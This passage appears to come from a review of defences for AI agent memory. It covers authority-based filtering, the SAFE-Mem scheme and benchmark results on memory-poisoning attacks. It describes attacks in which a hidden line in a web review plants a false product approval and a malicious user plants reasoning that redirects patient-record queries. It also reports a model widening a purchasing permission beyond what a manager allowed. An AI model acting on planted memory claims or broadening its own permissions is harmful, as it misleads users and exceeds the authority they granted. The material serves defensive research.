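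Cerruti and colleagues measured the cost of a strict source rule for permissions. Seven models kept records of who may do what in purchasing, computer security and finance, and two others decided from those records whether to carry out a request. A filter then kept a permission only if every source it cited came from someone entitled to grant it:

| | Unauthorized actions carried out | Legitimate actions carried out |
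|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| Source filter | 7.3% | 53.2% |

In finance, only 28% of legitimate actions remained. The filter deleted valid permissions because they also cited a colleague who had only mentioned them. A rule that limits a memory to the authority of its weakest source has this problem whenever a model adds an unnecessary source.

The filter also missed errors in records that cited the right person. In one case, a manager allowed purchases of lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limited the permission to lunches. The company's purchasing software later listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model widened the permission to match. A record like this can cite the manager and still overstate what the manager allowed.

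Periodically rebuilding the records from the full history worked better. It reduced unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average and kept 96% of the legitimate ones, though the models had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit can disappear quickly. In a small purchasing test, unauthorized actions returned to 48.1% after two further updates.

### Limiting what a memory may be used for

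Blocking a memory from every use is often unnecessary. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, let the same memory answer some requests but not others. They sort claims into five kinds, according to how much of the agent's behaviour each would control:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description reports what a source stated, while an attribute is a fact about someone, such as the city they live in. Each claim also has an authority, the strongest kind its source can establish. Users can establish any kind about themselves, but a web page, document or tool result can establish only a description. The claim then serves at the level

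level = min(kind, authority)

and the system withholds it from any request that needs a higher level. A third label, the scope, records whom the authority covers, so that one user can't set another's preferences.

In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to summarize a review of password managers and to remember that her team buys only services hosted in the EU. A hidden line in the review claims that her team has approved a product called LockNest. SAFE-Mem stores Alice's requirement as a rule and the supposed approval as a description. If she later asks what the review said, the assistant can mention LockNest. If she asks which product to roll out, the request needs a preference. The approval is stored only as a description, so the system leaves it out and the assistant recommends a product hosted in the EU.

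Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem and Louck's design on MPBench, Dash and colleagues' collection of memory attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of explicit requests to remember something that the agent later honoured.

| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7%, 75.9% | 49.8%, 79.5% | 10.9%, 71.5% | 41.1%, 78.3% |
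| MemLineage | 24.6%, 72.3% | 45.4%, 81.1% | 8.3%, 67.9% | 37.4%, 76.7% |
| Louck's design, strict | 2.7%, 9.6% | 2.4%, 9.6% | 0.5%, 2.4% | 1.4%, 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6%, 86.3% | 6.2%, 85.9% | 1.5%, 84.3% | 1.9%, 83.1% |

Li and colleagues' recall of 2% to 10% is compatible with the full usefulness that Louck reports, because the two studies applied different rules. Li and colleagues' strict rule keeps everything derived from outside content out of both answers and actions, whereas Louck's keeps it only out of actions. Users often put a request to remember something in the same message as a document, so the strict rule withholds both. When Li and colleagues instead restricted only security-relevant details, which is closer to Louck's description, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 39.4% of the time. That is consistent with Louck's stated limits, because the benchmark also counts an answer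 that endorses a planted claim as a successful attack.

SAFE-Mem avoids most of the loss by extracting what the user wants remembered from the user's sentences alone. An attacker gains little by changing the wording. When a planted text also asked the assistant to remember it, attack success on GPT-4o mini rose from 49.8% to 63.4% without a defence, but only from 6.2% to 7.6% with SAFE-Mem. The remaining attack rates may be overestimates. People who checked 200 answers disagreed with the automatic judge on 33, and in 27 of those the judge had counted an attack where the person had not.

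Withholding a claim also works better than labelling it. When the system showed GPT-4o mini the restricted claims labelled as descriptions, attack success rose from 6.2% to 19.6%. Similarly, in two of Xu and colleagues' tests, where the notes described their sources but nothing blocked the action, attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Warning labels on confident memories were just as unreliable in Kwon's experiments.

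Withholding claims lowered accuracy on questions about long conversations by about four percentage points on the two GPT models. SAFE-Mem still did better on these questions than an ordinary memory because it also keeps the speakers' own words. It needed 18% to 20% more calls to a language model. When a harmless document only suggested something about the user, the agent still later stated it as fact in about half the cases.

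The scope label matters most when several users share one memory. In a test with patient records, a malicious user planted reasoning that led the agent to look up the wrong patient. The agent still wrote the wrong query for 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of those queries before they ran. SAFE-Mem removed 2.0% of the memories that harmless questions would have used, while the strict version of Louck's design removed 70.4%.

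SAFE-Mem protects some answers as well as actions, but it does not protect against false claims about the world. A question about a news event needs only a description, which any web page can supply, so a false report passes as easily as a true one. A question about the user's own account needs an attribute, so the system should withhold the false playlist counts from Karunanidhi's test because they came through an untrusted channel. It would also withhold the true count if it had come through the same channel.
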